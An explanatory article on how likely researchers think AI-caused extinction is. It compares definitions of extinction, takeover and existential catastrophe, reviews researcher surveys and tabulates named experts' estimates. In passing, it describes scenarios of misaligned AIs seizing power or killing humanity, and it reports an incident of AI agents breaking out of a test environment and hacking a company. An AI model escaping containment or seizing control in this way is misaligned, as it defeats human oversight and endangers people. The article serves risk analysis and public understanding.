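# How likely researchers think AI extinction is, and why other AI catastrophes matter too

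## Extinction, takeover and other meanings of "doom"

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. Most of the concern is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Developers would have to align such a system, meaning they would have to get it to pursue the aims they intend. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do this. Researchers who have thought about the problem for years still disagree about how great the danger is. Some call disaster nearly certain, some put its probability at a few percent, and some dismiss the risk.

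People in the field often summarize their view as p(doom), their own probability that AI leads to disaster. The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and it spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to express alarm. It reached a much wider public in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed the post.

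Warnings about AI can refer to different outcomes. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers any sufficiently bad outcome. Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment work at OpenAI and that same week joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die". The loss of control he described might still leave many people alive.

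### The main terms

Extinction means the death of every human being, with no human descendants left. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that people live in nearly every environment on Earth, so to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Lesser disasters are called global catastrophes, a term for which ÓhÉigeartaigh finds no single crisp definition. One proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Another sets it at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, about eighty times as many.

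Existential catastrophe is a broader idea than extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Hilary Greaves, 2023) compares the definitions in use. The best known, Nick Bostrom's, covers both "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *The precipice* (Toby Ord, 2020) shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which could take the form of extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia with no way out.

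Both wordings depend on whether the harm is permanent. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, which would be horrifying but not existential because humanity could eventually recover.

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend, gain effectively all power over the world. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt excludes cases where a human group controls the AIs, or where the AIs traded with people for their power and largely honored the agreement. Disempowerment is broader and covers any loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. It could happen in a sudden coup or over decades as people hand more and more decisions to machines, and everyone may live comfortably throughout.

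Three circles show how these ideas fit together. The largest is existential catastrophe. Extinction and AI takeover are smaller circles that lie mostly inside it and partly overlap each other. One example for each region:

| Outcome | Extinction? | AI takeover? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs seize power and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AIs seize power and people live on under them | No | Yes | Usually |
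| People use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A few people use AI to rule the world, badly and for ever | No | No | Yes |
| An AI-assisted war kills a tenth of humanity and the survivors rebuild | No | No | No |

AI can contribute to extinction while doing exactly what its users ask, as in the pathogen example. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists more powerful warfare and faster, poorly governed bioscience among the routes to catastrophe, though he considers loss of control the route most directly linked to extinction.

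In 2023, Christiano made a related distinction between dying and having a bad future. He thought there was a good chance that AI systems would take over without killing everyone. He counted a takeover as bad because humanity would have given up control over its destiny, but he allowed that the result might not be terrible by some objective standard (hence the "usually" in the table). He also distinguished dying now from dying later. AI might speed up technological change so much that people are killed soon afterwards by something else, such as a more destructive war. Christiano would not call those deaths "from AI", but he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting. Someone who does count them will report a higher risk from the same beliefs.

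### Hard cases

Under Greenblatt's unusually careful definition, extinction means that an AI takeover causes everyone to die within 300 years of it happening. It isn't extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very unlike a human being. Greenblatt doesn't count people as dead if they agree to become uploads, which are digital minds made by scanning a brain and running it as software. He does count forced uploading as death if the person would object on reflection. He would also count all eight billion people as dead if an AI altered their brains to make them highly approving of the AI, even though their bodies would still be alive.

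If an AI wrecked the biosphere through its industrial expansion but kept 4,000 people alive in a shelter, humanity would have survived by Greenblatt's definition but gone extinct under the rules of one large forecasting tournament. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the organisers drew the line for extinction at 5,000 people and asked a separate question about the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. For Bostrom and Ord, the number of survivors hardly matters, because humanity would still have lost nearly everything it might have become. If the AI also stopped the captives from having children, Greenblatt's definition would count this as extinction too, because the last of them would die well within the 300 years.

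Now suppose that everybody freely chooses to become a digital mind, until no biological humans remain. A biologist would call *Homo sapiens* extinct. Greenblatt would not, and the clause about human descendants gives the same answer. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on something nobody knows, namely whether uploads would have any experiences. Greaves argues that the thing to care about is the survival of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient, whatever its species. If the uploads felt nothing, a population of volunteers would have thrown away most of what mattered by mistake. (One could also doubt, in that case, how informed their choice had been.)

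Greaves similarly holds that replacing humanity with intelligent, sentient AI systems need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She allows that even AI without feelings might avoid one by creating large numbers of other beings whose lives go well. Ord takes a similar view, and *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his remark that he does not mean "humanity" to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. So human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if our successors shared human values and built a good future guided by them. Perhaps the last humans would die peacefully of old age, since it is hard to see why systems that really shared human values would kill them. But someone who cares mainly about people alive today, or about their grandchildren, may find this conclusion irrelevant, which is a good reason to keep "extinction" and "existential catastrophe"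 separate.

A permanent world dictatorship leaves humanity alive. If people run it, using obedient AI as their police, no AI has taken over either. The usual name for such a seizure is a power grab, and when a regime or a set of values becomes fixed for a very long time, the word is lock-in. Greaves counts a permanent, oppressive world regime as an existential catastrophe, but how permanent must it be? She considers a dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because the good future remains possible. Greaves rejects that reading and turns to expected value, which is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, all added up. In simplified form, an event is an existential catastrophe if

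E(before) − E(after the event) > α × [E(before) − E(after immediate extinction)]

where E is the expected value of the future and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future was worth 100 before the dictators took power, extinction is worth 0, and a future under the regime is worth 5. A revolt has a 1% chance of succeeding, which would restore the full 100. The expected value after the seizure is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The loss is about 94, above the threshold of 90, so the seizure counts even though a revolt might reverse it. If the revolt succeeded, Greaves would describe it as a second event, with a benefit as large as the seizure's harm.

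In another of her cases, only the dictator's inner circle knows that AI has made revolt hopeless, and everyone else rationally keeps hoping for the rest of history. Greaves is inclined to say that the catastrophe happens when the dictator seizes power, and that any later discovery of the truth is only evidence that it happened. If she is right, people could live through an existential catastrophe without knowing it.

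### Why one person gives several numbers

P(doom) is hard to interpret because people use it for the probability of different events. Herman Cappelen and colleagues, in *AI Survival Stories* (2026), use it for the probability that AI will destroy humanity. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that it can refer to AI takeover, extinction, extinction due to takeover or the loss of all future value, and thinks the numbers for these are "pretty different". Disempowerment causes the most confusion. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count it as doom. The respondents were volunteers on a web forum, so the poll is weak evidence about the field, but even they did not agree on the word's meaning. *Levels of Doom* offers a partial explanation: many people already feel that they have no power over the world and are doing fine, so a future without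 human control does not strike them as a disaster. Yet even moderate permanent disempowerment falls under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, as a commenter on *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* points out. A person can therefore consistently think that extinction is unlikely and existential catastrophe is likely.

In 2023, Christiano guessed that there was a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that time. By "most people" he meant more than half, so even the 20% figure is not an extinction estimate. He also warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything in between.

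Conditions multiply the numbers further. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened; an unconditional probability takes everything into account, including the chance that the other event never happens. The two connect by multiplication:

P(takeover and extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

Suppose someone sees a 30% chance of an AI takeover this century and a 25% chance that everyone dies if there is one (25% is also Greenblatt's rough guess). Their probability of extinction through takeover is then 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, or 7.5%. The remaining 22.5% is the probability of a takeover with survivors. Their total extinction risk is higher than 7.5%, because it also includes extinction without a takeover, from the engineered pathogen or the war.

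The 30% may itself be the product of two probabilities, such as a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century and a 50% chance that it takes over once it exists. This person could then truthfully give a journalist a p(doom) of 50%, 30% or 7.5%.

Estimates also depend on assumptions about human effort. Christiano's headline figures took into account that people will try to prevent a takeover, and he gave a much higher figure for a world in which nobody tries. Quoting a figure that assumes no prevention as a forecast exaggerates the risk the researcher expects, while a figure that includes prevention understates how dangerous the technology would be if left alone.

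Estimates of p(doom) can also cover different periods. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several things people mean by the term, including death within 5 to 10 years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do). A commenter on King's piece describes a coherent position that gives a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100, because today's language models will not become AGI but real AGI will be hard to align. Differing periods also complicate any comparison between Hubinger's figure, which covers ten years, and Greenblatt's, which covers three centuries after a takeover. If an AI seized power in 2030 and humans gradually died out over the next two hundred years, Greenblatt's definition would count that as extinction, but Hubinger's ten-year estimate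 would not.

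## What surveys of researchers have found

Polls of computer scientists about dangerous machines go back at least to 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 colleagues in Britain and the United States. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

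*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes Michie's poll and reports a new one from 2012 and 2013. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The 170 people who replied, out of 549, gave the worst outcome, "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", an average of 18%.

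The average combines groups that gave very different answers. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 24%, and people from a conference on the philosophy of AI gave 18%. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and they gave 8%. Members of the Greek association for AI gave 6%. The general-intelligence group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, partly because 65% of them answered, compared with 10% of the Greek association. The two groups with the highest figures came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. A different mix of invitations could easily have produced an average half as high. "Existential catastrophe" is also broader than extinction, so none of these figures is an estimate of the probability of extinction.

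### The AI Impacts survey

In January 2024, news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the survey and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* two years after the survey. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part.

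Each participant answered two questions about the worst outcomes. The first used nearly the same five-point scale as the 2012–13 poll, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" at the bottom. Participants had to answer it assuming that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the second, each person randomly received one of three wordings, none of which contained that assumption.

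| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within the next hundred years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

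The median is the middle answer, so a median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more. For the second wording in the table, the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority with very high estimates pulled it up. A journalist could use either number to describe "what researchers think", but the mean is about three times the median and would make researchers sound more worried.

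People asked the narrower question in the third row gave slightly higher probabilities than those asked the broader question in the second. Consistent answers would be the same or lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment. The gap is small and might be due to chance, but naming a cause can also make an outcome easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

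Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a mean probability of 23% for extremely good outcomes and 9% for extremely bad ones.

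The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016. From 2016 to 2023, the median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% to 10%. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrived, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, even though respondents now expected human-level AI thirteen years sooner.

Grace ran another round of the survey in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists the results as "coming soon". When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. The journal paper published that October covers only 2022 and 2023, so it shows what researchers thought three years ago, before AI systems could do much of what they do now.

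### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London, seems at first to contradict these findings. The team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently written AI preprints to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 completed responses. The survey asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

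Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). In response to another question, 87% of the researchers said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

The 3.4% leaves out some closely related fears. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, and 1.0% named disempowerment. Together, the three categories account for at most 8.4%, about the same share as misinformation. The total could be lower because some answers may fall under more than one category. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, largely answers no but writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future systems.

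The two surveys measured different things. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI ends humanity and a 95% chance that AI-made propaganda damages elections within a few years. This person would put the probability of extinction at 5% but may well name propaganda as their biggest worry, because it is nearly certain and already under way. Naming propaganda doesn't imply that a researcher thinks extinction is impossible, and giving a 5% estimate doesn't imply that they worry a lot about extinction.

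The same pattern appears within the AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. If the London team had asked this group its open question, misinformation would probably have ranked above extinction there too.

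Very few researchers named extinction, even though it is so much worse than anything else on the list that someone who really believed in a 5% chance of it might be expected to name it. Perhaps researchers, like most people, worry about what is near and vivid, or perhaps some write "5%" as a polite way of saying "unlikely". Beliefs about general AI also matter. In the London survey, about 5% of those who think general AI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who do not.

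O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data support only the weaker claim that the dangers of superintelligence are rarely foremost in researchers' minds. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed.

Some surveys also ask researchers how fast they want AI to progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), a news report from November, describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. In 2023, the AI Impacts team asked researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. A slower pace was chosen by 35%, the current pace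 by 27% and a faster one by 39%.

Opinion has shifted a lot if the same kinds of people answered both times, but a different sample or a differently worded question could account for much of the change. The result is also weak evidence of views on extinction, because someone can want a slowdown out of concern about jobs, cyberattacks or the concentration of wealth. Policy views and fears were only loosely related among the 2023 respondents. While 55% attributed other people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

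### Safety specialists and forecasters

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the "probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

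Most of these people chose their careers because they think the danger is serious, so a high median was almost guaranteed. One critic objected that the organisers had also drawn the guests from a particular intellectual circle, which the critic thought represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers granted that an event about existential risk selects for some shared beliefs, but thought the critic overstated how much this had shaped the answers.

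The comments that attendees added are more informative than the median, because two people could both answer 25% while disagreeing about whether anyone will be alive in 2100. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad. Another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and would most likely happen indirectly, such as through a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. A third feared that ceding control would probably lead to extinction too. Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. Some would exclude a future in which AIs run everything but human preferences still shape it.

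Professional forecasters are at the other end of the range. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) estimated various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. This is the tournament that drew the line for extinction at 5,000 survivors. Grace and colleagues give its results for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

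| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risk | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts (15 people) | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the most worried 5% of participants gave a probability of 37% or more, and the least worried 5% gave about one in a million or less.

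The tournament question's great advantage over the others is that it was only about extinction. That probably explains part of the gap between its figures and the 25% from the summit, but it can't explain the twelvefold gap between superforecasters and existential-risk experts, because both groups answered the same question.

In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents only had to find such a catastrophe plausible, so someone who gave it one chance in a thousand could still agree.

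### Objections to the wording

For anyone interested in extinction, the most serious fault of the AI Impacts questions is that they combine it with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who gives 2% to extinction and 18% to people surviving without any control over their future will answer 20%, and so will one who gives the full 20% to extinction. The published medians don't distinguish between these views. Answers to the "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" question were similar, but that doesn't help much, since extinction is only an example in that question.

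Surveys can use separate questions for different AI catastrophes. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, treats loss of control and mass death as different events. A third of respondents expected AI to be operating irreversibly beyond human control within ten years, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people by 2050. These respondents are not AI researchers, and the two results use different measures, but it is clear which event each number describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers an even more specific event. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies slide into authoritarianism by 2040.

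Some researchers think the survey questions exaggerate the danger. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some require respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, complaining that the questions invite speculation about human extinction without naming any mechanism.

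It is fair to criticize the question that everybody received for assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Someone who gives it a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of ending in disaster if it does, puts the overall chance of such a disaster at only 2.5%. But the other three wordings don't contain the assumption, and their medians were no lower. The wording that came closest to naming a mechanism, human inability to control AI, drew the highest answers, so a more specific question would not necessarily have produced lower estimates.

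Grace answers the broader criticism by arguing that it matters whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. This seems right, but it does not show that the resulting percentages are accurate.

Strong evidence shows that wording changes researchers' answers about the future of AI. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts put a 50% chance on this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Asking for the year when the task milestone would reach a given probability, rather than its probability by a given year, cut the expected wait from 34 years to 17.

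Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. When Karger's team asked college graduates about existential risk from AI, the answers under two forms of the question differed by a factor of almost a million. Graduates who had first seen example odds for rare events gave much lower estimates. People who rarely deal with rare events may write 5% simply because it is a familiar small number. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and Grace and colleagues point out that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. However, people who already find the risk alarming are likely to think about it more, so this is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that high estimates come from inexperience with small probabilities.

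### Who answers, and who does not

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers replied more often than unworried ones, the results would overstate the field's concern.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results, as one extreme case shows. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, polled the audience at a talk about that book. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) used almost the same question as AI Impacts, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer among 89 attendees was about 50% before the talk, ten times the researchers' median, and about 70% afterwards.

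AI Impacts took several steps against this kind of bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid people to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Even if everyone who left or skipped a question had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%. Critics have also noted that some of the survey's funding comes from groups that campaign on existential risk. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it went on payments meant to reduce bias.

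These results don't show what the people who never opened the survey think. A rough calculation suggests that a moderate response bias could have produced the 5% median, though AI Impacts argues that it would take a massive one. On the question that everyone received, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If researchers with such views were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be half, and with any stronger bias the true median would be below 5%. Response rates do differ by that much between some groups. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, though they were too few to change the total much. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates, which would bias the result downward. Correcting for a moderate upward bias would lower the median to perhaps 3% or 4%,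 which would not eliminate the concern.

The best argument against a large selection bias comes from the respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Hardly any of them can have taken part because they felt strongly about the subject, and their median estimate was also 5%. However, because they had thought so little about it, they also had the least basis for an estimate.

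Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raises two other doubts in Scientific American. Busy senior researchers may ignore survey requests, which would leave younger and more opinionated respondents. Seniority made little difference to the estimates, so this is less of a concern. Mitchell also notes that the team left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This criticism is valid, because researchers who study discrimination or privacy might well have given different answers.

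The London survey has similar problems. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, but that counts everyone who began the questionnaire, and the responses they analysed amount to about 4% of the invitations. They offered no payment, and they accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field.

### Whether AI researchers can forecast

Researchers who know how to build AI systems may not know how those systems will affect the world. Whether AI causes extinction depends on politics, warfare and biology as much as on machine learning, and specialists in other fields have often made poor forecasts. Grace and colleagues themselves say that the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth. Their respondents disagreed so widely that most must be far off, whatever happens.

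Researchers have also misjudged progress in their own field. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable mathematical theorems, and that order has proved wrong. Kestin and Soares note that AI also reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasting specialists had predicted. These mistakes make it harder to favor the superforecasters' extinction estimate of 0.38% because of their good record on ordinary questions, or the AI experts' 3% because of their technical knowledge. The mistakes don't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

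Grace defends the surveys on more modest grounds. Even if the thousands of answers are poor forecasts, they show that some people who work in AI take the danger seriously, which used to be denied. Governments must also act on some guess about the future, and one pooled from many informed people may be better than a single adviser's opinion. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and wants funders to pay for a proper assessment of each risk and benefit. Despite their disagreement, Grace would also rather see people study the dangers closely than act on the exact numbers.

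## What leading researchers say, and what their numbers refer to

Unlike anonymous survey respondents, well-known researchers speak under their own names, so it is often possible to find out what they meant by a number like "5%". But most of their figures come from an interview or a social media post, and people then repeat the number without the event or time period it refers to. In September 2026, several such figures reached a mass audience within two days.

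### The September 2026 episode

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure the companies are under, but he did not call it fake. He said researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

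Coxon warned that his colleagues believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave the probability, which he put at over 10% for the next decade. He was replying in support of Coxon less than an hour and a half later, according to the times on the posts in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The end of the decade was about four years away, so Hubinger's figure covers a much longer period than Coxon's warning.

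Other employees joined in the next day. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who used to work at Google DeepMind, said the fear was common among colleagues. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of "literal extinction", but he saw a number of ways AI could go badly and thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid them all.

That Wednesday, Paul Christiano published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", mainly because AI may soon automate AI research. He also warned that "most people could die" after a permanent loss of control of superintelligence. In a footnote, he put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Christiano did not mention extinction, but Chivers (2026) covered the statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers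 reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* the same day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) that he thought 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, though nobody knows how to produce a good estimate. (The site credits the figure of over 10% to Coxon, but it was Hubinger's.) Hinton also said that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now thinks it may come within ten.

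Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, signed an open letter in October with Hinton and about 400 scientists (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The signatories want an international organisation that would write rules for containing models with hacking abilities and keep track of any that escape. The need was already clear in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could still sign such a letter, so we can infer little from it about Bengio's current estimate.

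### Who predicts what

The table gives the most recent clear statements from twelve researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares share a row, and Christiano has two because his figures changed during the autumn. A dash means the statement has no firm date.

| Person | Date | Event | Time horizon | Number | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | None | None, but close to certain | How likely anyone is to build it |
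| Evan Hubinger | Sept. 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Whether AI companies slow down |
| Neel Nanda | Sept. 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | None | At least 10% | The period |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades, perhaps ten years or less | 10–20% | Which of these periods the number covers |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | About 20% | What counts as catastrophic |
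| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | Whether anyone dies |
| Buck Shlegeris | — | AI takeover | Ten years | About 35% | How many people die |
| Paul Christiano | Sept. 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | How many people die |
| Paul Christiano | Nov. 2026 | AI takeover | One year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | How many people die |
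| Joshua Achiam | — | Misaligned AI kills all humans | By 2032 | About one in a million, by another researcher's account | Which step he finds unlikely |
| Andrew Ng | 2023 | Human extinction through AI | None | None; struggles to see "any meaningful risk" | The chance of other permanent harm |
| Yann LeCun | Quoted Sept. 2026 | "Doom" | None | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | How likely a nuclear holocaust is |

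Four of these people have given figures of around 10%, but the figures refer to at least three different things. Hubinger meant extinction within ten years. Christiano meant a takeover within one year, which some or most people might survive. Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, meant extinction but gave no time period. He called his figure "ridiculously high" in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. If Nanda meant this whole century, he may be less worried about the next ten years than Hubinger is.

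Hinton's estimate is harder to pin down because he has changed his probability and his time horizon separately. In 2024 he said he thought the risk was more than 50%. By autumn 2026 he was using 10% to 20%, while saying the danger had come much closer. A careful forecaster who decided that the danger might arrive in ten years instead of thirty would normally raise their estimate for the next ten years, but Hinton has never claimed to forecast that way.

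Amodei and Hubinger, who both work at Anthropic, may well agree about the risk, although Amodei's 25% looks more pessimistic than Hubinger's "over 10%". Amodei's wording would also cover, for example, a permanent dictatorship or a biological attack that killed a hundred million people. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, he has also given a range of 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and "catastrophic" is just as open to interpretation.

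Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gives the highest number in the table, roughly 35% for a takeover within ten years. Comparing it with Hubinger's number requires an estimate of the chance that a takeover kills everybody, which Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt guesses is 25%. If Shlegeris agreed, his probability of extinction through takeover would be 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9%, which is close to Hubinger's figure. The match is rough because the deaths could come long after the takeover. But two people with almost the same view could give a journalist 35% and 10% if one meant takeover and the other meant extinction.

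Researchers also sometimes give the same number for different outcomes. In 2023, Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at around 20%. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind also said about 20% that year, but the interviewer had asked for Krakovna's own chance of dying from AI before 2100. A person could die from AI in a disaster that most of humanity survives.

### Christiano's several numbers

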